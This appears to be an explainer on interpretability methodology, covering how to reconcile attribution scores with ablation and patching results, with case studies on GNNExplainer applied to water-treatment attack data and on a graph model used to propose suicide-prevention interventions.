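One way to decide whether a question is about the model or the world is to imagine training a second model on the same data. If the answer could be different for that model, the question is about the model, as with "Why did this network reject the applicant?" The question "Would a higher income make the applicant more likely to repay?" is about the world, because its answer is the same whichever model the bank uses.

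This step comes first because even an exact experiment on the model can't answer a question about the world, as the bug reports in the subscription example showed. Answering such a question requires an experiment or a causal argument about the world. The remaining steps only help with understanding the model.

### Matching the estimands

The next step is to write down what each number measures, because differences in definition are common and easy to fix. For the attention head, the two descriptions might look like this:

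| | Attribution | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The head's output | The head's output |
| Replacement value | Its average over other prompts | Zero |
| Output | Logit margin between two answers | Probability of the right answer |
| Position | Last token | Every token |
| Averaging | Mean size of the score | Mean effect, with its sign |

Any of the last four rows could explain the disagreement. The head may have a large effect on the margin and almost none on the probability. If the margin falls from 6 logits to 4, the probability of the right answer (out of the two) falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, while the same 2-logit fall from 1 to −1 takes it from 73% to 27%. Averaging can also hide an effect. If the head raises the margin by 2 on half the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the rest, its mean effect is 0 but the mean size of its effect is 2.

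Joshi and colleagues point out that a score for one input doesn't establish how the model generally behaves. To support a general claim, they recommend averaging the effect of an explicit intervention over a stated distribution of inputs, then checking whether the result holds with other replacement values.

The quickest test is to match all the choices between the two methods at once, including the replacement value, output and position. If the disagreement disappears, restoring the original choices one at a time will show which of them caused it. Researchers should base the choices on the question they are asking and fix them before seeing the results. Otherwise, with three replacement values, three outputs and two positions, they could try 18 versions of the comparison, and one may agree by luck.

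Some attributions can't estimate the same quantity as the intervention. A Shapley value, for example, measures a feature's share of the output. In that case, the disagreement isn't an error, and which number to use depends on the question being asked.

### Measuring the disputed items

If two results still differ after matching, at least one is a poor estimate, because both now estimate the same quantity. For attribution patching, the remedy is to run the actual patch on the disputed items, usually those near the top of only one ranking. Patching a few items on which the methods agree will also show whether the errors are limited to the disputed ones.

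A patch is exact for one prompt, but an average over prompts still has sampling error. Suppose ablating the head lowers the margin by an average of 0.3 over 20 prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% interval runs from −0.4 to 1.0, so an attribution score of 0.8 doesn't contradict the ablation. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take 225 prompts.

Completeness provides another check for integrated gradients and Shapley values. If the output is 5 above the baseline output and the integrated gradients add up to 4.1, the software probably used too few steps along the path. That needs fixing before the attributions are compared with an ablation.

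### Checking the intervention

Exact measurements show what the altered model does. Four checks help to decide whether they also show how the unaltered model works.

The measured effect of an intervention can depend on the replacement value. For example, if a model outputs x and x is 3, replacing x with zero lowers the output by 3, but replacing it with an average of 5 raises the output by 2. If an effect keeps its sign and rough size under several reasonable replacements, the choice hardly matters. Otherwise, researchers have to state which replacement they used when they report the conclusion.

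**Joint removals.** Dividing the effect of removing two parts together by the sum of their separate effects gives a ratio that is 1 if the effects add up. A ratio well above 1 suggests that one part compensates when the other is removed. The ratio was 1.9 for the name movers and backup heads in GPT-2 Small. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the output needs both parts, as with min(x₁, x₂), where the ratio is ½. Testing every pair of 20 disputed parts takes 190 runs per prompt, so it makes sense to start with parts that do similar jobs.

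An intervention may put the model in a state it never reaches by itself. To check for this, researchers can measure whether the altered activations are farther from natural ones than natural ones are from each other. They can also repeat the intervention with a value from a real run. If the effect disappears, the original result may have come from the unnatural state.

Repeating the intervention on new prompts shows whether its effect extends beyond the original examples, and rerunning the explainer shows whether its feature ranking is stable. A claim about an architecture also requires repeating these tests on several separately trained models.

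### Reporting what remains

Some disagreements remain after every check, such as the one between the two directions in the three-unit network, which both passed the same tests. A useful report then gives both results, the quantity each one estimates, and the range of effects under different replacement values. Sarpong and Commey also want studies to state the assumptions behind each attribution: the value function, the reference, any path or distribution of perturbations, and any rule for passing scores back through the network.

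A conclusion should be no stronger than the experimental evidence. "Replacing this head's output lowered the margin by 2 logits on these 100 prompts" is a safer conclusion than "this head is the mechanism".

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and compared the wording of each claim with the method behind it. In 53.5% of cases, a reader could take the wording to mean more than the method supports. The figure fell to 47% when they excused conventional phrases such as "the circuit". They used language models to classify the claims, and the models agreed only moderately with each other. Joshi and colleagues also warn against treating the result as evidence that the underlying findings are unreliable.

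### Common patterns

The pattern of disagreement can suggest which test to run first.

| Pattern | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| High score and no effect | A backup takes over. The score describes a probe or a correlated feature. Positive and negative effects cancel in the average. | Look at effects on single prompts, recompute the score for the model that the intervention changes, then remove the item together with likely backups. |
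| Low score and large effect | The gradient is flat at the starting point. Effects along different routes cancel in the estimate. The replacement value is unnatural. | Move the item to its replacement value in several steps, then repeat with a value from a real run. |
| Opposite signs | One number describes adding the item and the other removing it. The replacement values lie on different sides of the actual value. The output rises and then falls. | Check the sign conventions, then measure the output at several points between the replacement and actual values. |
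| Same top items but different sizes | One method divides a joint effect and the other gives each item the full effect. The outputs have different scales. | Use the same output, then compare the sum of the scores with the effect of removing the items together. |

### Three positions on what settles the matter

Some researchers treat interventions as the reference standard and judge attributions by how well they predict the interventions' effects. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* takes this position. The argument for it is strong in neural networks because researchers can repeat a run with the same input and weights and change only one activation, so no hidden common cause can produce the difference between the two runs. The main objection is that the result still depends on the replacement value and on how other parts of the network respond, so even an exact intervention can support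 a wrong account of how the network normally works.

A second position is that the right method depends on the question. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually "ill-posed", because each method satisfies different mathematical requirements, and choosing a method means choosing which requirements to keep. In their view, every attribution rests on assumptions. This position can excuse a method that is inaccurate. On the flattening curve, if the question is how much the output falls when x returns to zero, the answer is 0.993, so an attribution of 0.034 is wrong.

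In 2025, Neel Nanda and others argued for a more practical approach, judging interpretability methods by their success on test tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test task but fail at the real one. As an example, they cite probes on sparse-autoencoder features that failed when the data changed.

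They themselves draw on causal inference, and want researchers to state the estimand, the set of interventions that would measure it, and the equivalence class, meaning the hypotheses that the available experiments can't tell apart. Two iron filings, one magnetised, look and weigh the same, so they remain in one equivalence class until someone tests them with a magnet. Similarly, two circuits that respond identically to every patch in a study remain equally good explanations.

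Joshi and colleagues also use their refusal example to explain what each kind of evidence supports. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Observational: a layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Interventional: replacing the activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only refusal mechanism, or the result will hold for new jailbreaks |
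| Counterfactual: for one successful jailbreak, a particular change would have led to refusal | The change would have caused a refusal on that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

A claim can go wrong because the evidence is too weak for that kind of claim, as when someone uses a probe to argue that a layer causes refusal. It can also go wrong when the evidence is of the right kind but fits several answers, as when someone patches one circuit and concludes that it is the only one that produces the behavior.

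These positions lead to different advice when both numbers are exact. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), people who treat interventions as the standard will choose 6 for x₁, because removing it changes the output by 6. The second position is more convincing here, because 6 is right for someone deciding whether to remove x₁, while the attribution of 3 is right for someone dividing up the output. But if the question is what happens when a part changes, the intervention is the standard and the attribution is a prediction of it. Stating the estimand makes the choice explicit, but people still have to choose, and they can choose poorly. For example, the effect of zeroing a neuron is a poor estimand if the neuron's value is never near zero.

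### Finding the fault in a water-treatment plant

Evangelatos, Diou and colleagues (2026), in *From Graphs to Gradients*, tested GNNExplainer on data from SWaT, a working water-treatment plant built for security research. In one attack they describe, the attacker freezes a tank's level sensor at a low reading, so the controller keeps the inflow pump running and the outlet valve closed until the tank overflows.

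In a study published in July, researchers used a dataset's attack labels to test whether explanation methods rank the true causes of a plant incident first. GNNExplainer's top variable was almost never a true cause. The researchers' own method did much better, and its top variable was nearly always correct when they included enough of the plant's variables.

An operator looking for the fault wants to know what failed in the plant, whereas GNNExplainer identifies which edges and features are enough to preserve a trained network's prediction. If the network uses the pump that never stops to recognise the overflow, a correct explanation will highlight the pump and not the frozen sensor. GNNExplainer would then score zero on the test even though it explained the network perfectly. Evangelatos and colleagues acknowledge that it explains the model and not the plant. Their result is a good reason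 not to use this explainer and network to find faults, but it doesn't show that the explanations are wrong.

To find out, researchers would need to test the network itself. Evangelatos and colleagues don't report its architecture, its accuracy, or how removing the top-ranked variables affects its predictions. Researchers could remove those variables and, in a separate test, the frozen sensor. If only removing the sensor changed the prediction, GNNExplainer would have missed an input the network depends on. If only removing the top-ranked variables changed it, the explanation would be right about what the network depends on, but the network would be the wrong tool for finding the fault.

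Replacing the sensor's frozen reading with its true reading during the attack, which is high, may also make the network sound the alarm. The controller normally stops the pump when the tank is full, so a high reading with the pump still running is abnormal too. A low reading that fits the rest of the data is a more natural replacement, although the frozen reading may already be close to it.

An experiment on the plant would give the best evidence for the question about the plant. Researchers could repeat the attack under the same conditions but give the controller the true sensor reading. If the pump then stops and the tank doesn't overflow, the false reading caused the overflow. Unlike correcting the number in the network's input, this experiment lets the pump and valve respond.

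The researchers' own method needs the same test. It uses an "energy" function that is low for normal states of the plant and high for abnormal ones, and one of its scores is the size of the energy's derivative with respect to each variable. Suppose the energy includes the term

½(x₁ − x₂)²

where x₁ is the sensor reading and x₂ is the level that the flow meters imply. If the sensor reads 0.2 and the flow meters imply 1.0, this term adds −0.8 to the derivative for x₁ and 0.8 to the derivative for x₂. It shows that the two disagree but not which one is false. Other terms can break the tie, but Evangelatos and colleagues say that the direction of cause and effect has to come from knowledge of the plant and the timing of events.

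The labels also need checking. The researchers say the labels record which sensors and actuators were affected during an attack. If those include a pump that only responded to the false reading, a method could get a perfect score for ranking a consequence of the attack first.

### From a graph model to suicide prevention

*Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (Tian and Srivastava, August 2026) uses counterfactuals to propose interventions. One of its datasets, drawn from interviews with active-duty military personnel, covers 241 people and the social ties between them. Tian and Srivastava trained a graph convolutional network (GCN) on it to predict who is at risk, based on reported suicidal thoughts.

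For each of the 51 people the network classified as at risk, a search changes their features or social surroundings one step at a time. At each step, it makes the change that lowers the predicted risk most, stopping when the prediction flips. A second search combines these changes into a small set of rules that covers as many people as possible.

When the search could change any feature, changing race to multiracial alone flipped 30 of the 51 predictions. With race and other demographic features fixed, eight rules covered all 51 people. The broadest rule changed people's career plan to staying until retirement and covered 22 people. Another rule, becoming satisfied, covered 13 more. Based on these rules, Tian and Srivastava propose career counselling, treatment for depression and changes to people's peer groups.

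Most of the flips are direct measurements of the network, so approximation error is not the main concern. But the proposals are about people. The quantity that matters for career counselling is

E[Y | do(offer counselling)] − E[Y | do(don't offer it)]

where Y is a measure of suicidal thoughts some months later, averaged over people at risk. Coverage instead counts people whose predicted label changes. It also counts some people because a rule includes the changes their own counterfactual required, which is weaker evidence than running the network with the rule applied.

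The rules need another check even when used only as evidence about the network, because some contradict each other. Staying until retirement lowers the predicted risk for some people, while definitely leaving lowers it for others. One rule changes people's status to satisfied, and another changes it to dissatisfied. Tian and Srivastava attribute such contradictions to differences between subgroups.

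Another possible cause is how the data encode categories. Each career plan has its own column, with a 1 for the person's actual plan and a 0 for the others. If the search sets a new column to 1 without resetting the old one to 0, it creates a person with two career plans, and the lower risk may be the network's response to an impossible input. The same error could explain why changing race to multiracial, White, Asian or Black lowered the predicted risk for different people. Checking the altered inputs would quickly show whether this error occurred.

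Interactions look like a smaller problem. In 5,000 random trials, the joint effect was mostly 0.9 to 1.1 times the sum of the separate effects. Retraining the network several times to see whether the same rules appear would be more useful, especially since the test set had only about 48 people. The rules about peers also need retesting. The search changes particular ties or peers and then generalizes the result to a condition, such as more than half of someone's peers planning to retire, but other peer groups that meet the condition may not have the same effect.

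Even if the rules hold up, they are still only hypotheses about people. Depression might make someone want to leave the military and also lead to suicidal thoughts, in which case changing the career plan alone would not help. Suicidal thoughts might also change the plan. Repeated interviews could show whether the plan or the thoughts usually change first, but they couldn't rule out a common cause. A counsellor also can't set someone's career plan the way a researcher sets a column in a dataset.

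Tian and Srivastava say that possibly none of their hypotheses are causal, and that the method is meant to help social scientists design studies. That is a reasonable use, but the same article suggests "mandatory career development workshops", which the evidence doesn't yet support. The next step would be a randomised trial of voluntary counselling, with clinical supervision and standard care for everyone. The trial should assign whole military units to each group, because peers influence one another, and it should measure suicidal thoughts directly.

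Evaluating a proposal to rearrange peer groups would require outcomes for everyone in the affected units, because moving a supportive peer closer to one person may take that peer away from another, and the coverage count doesn't include that loss.
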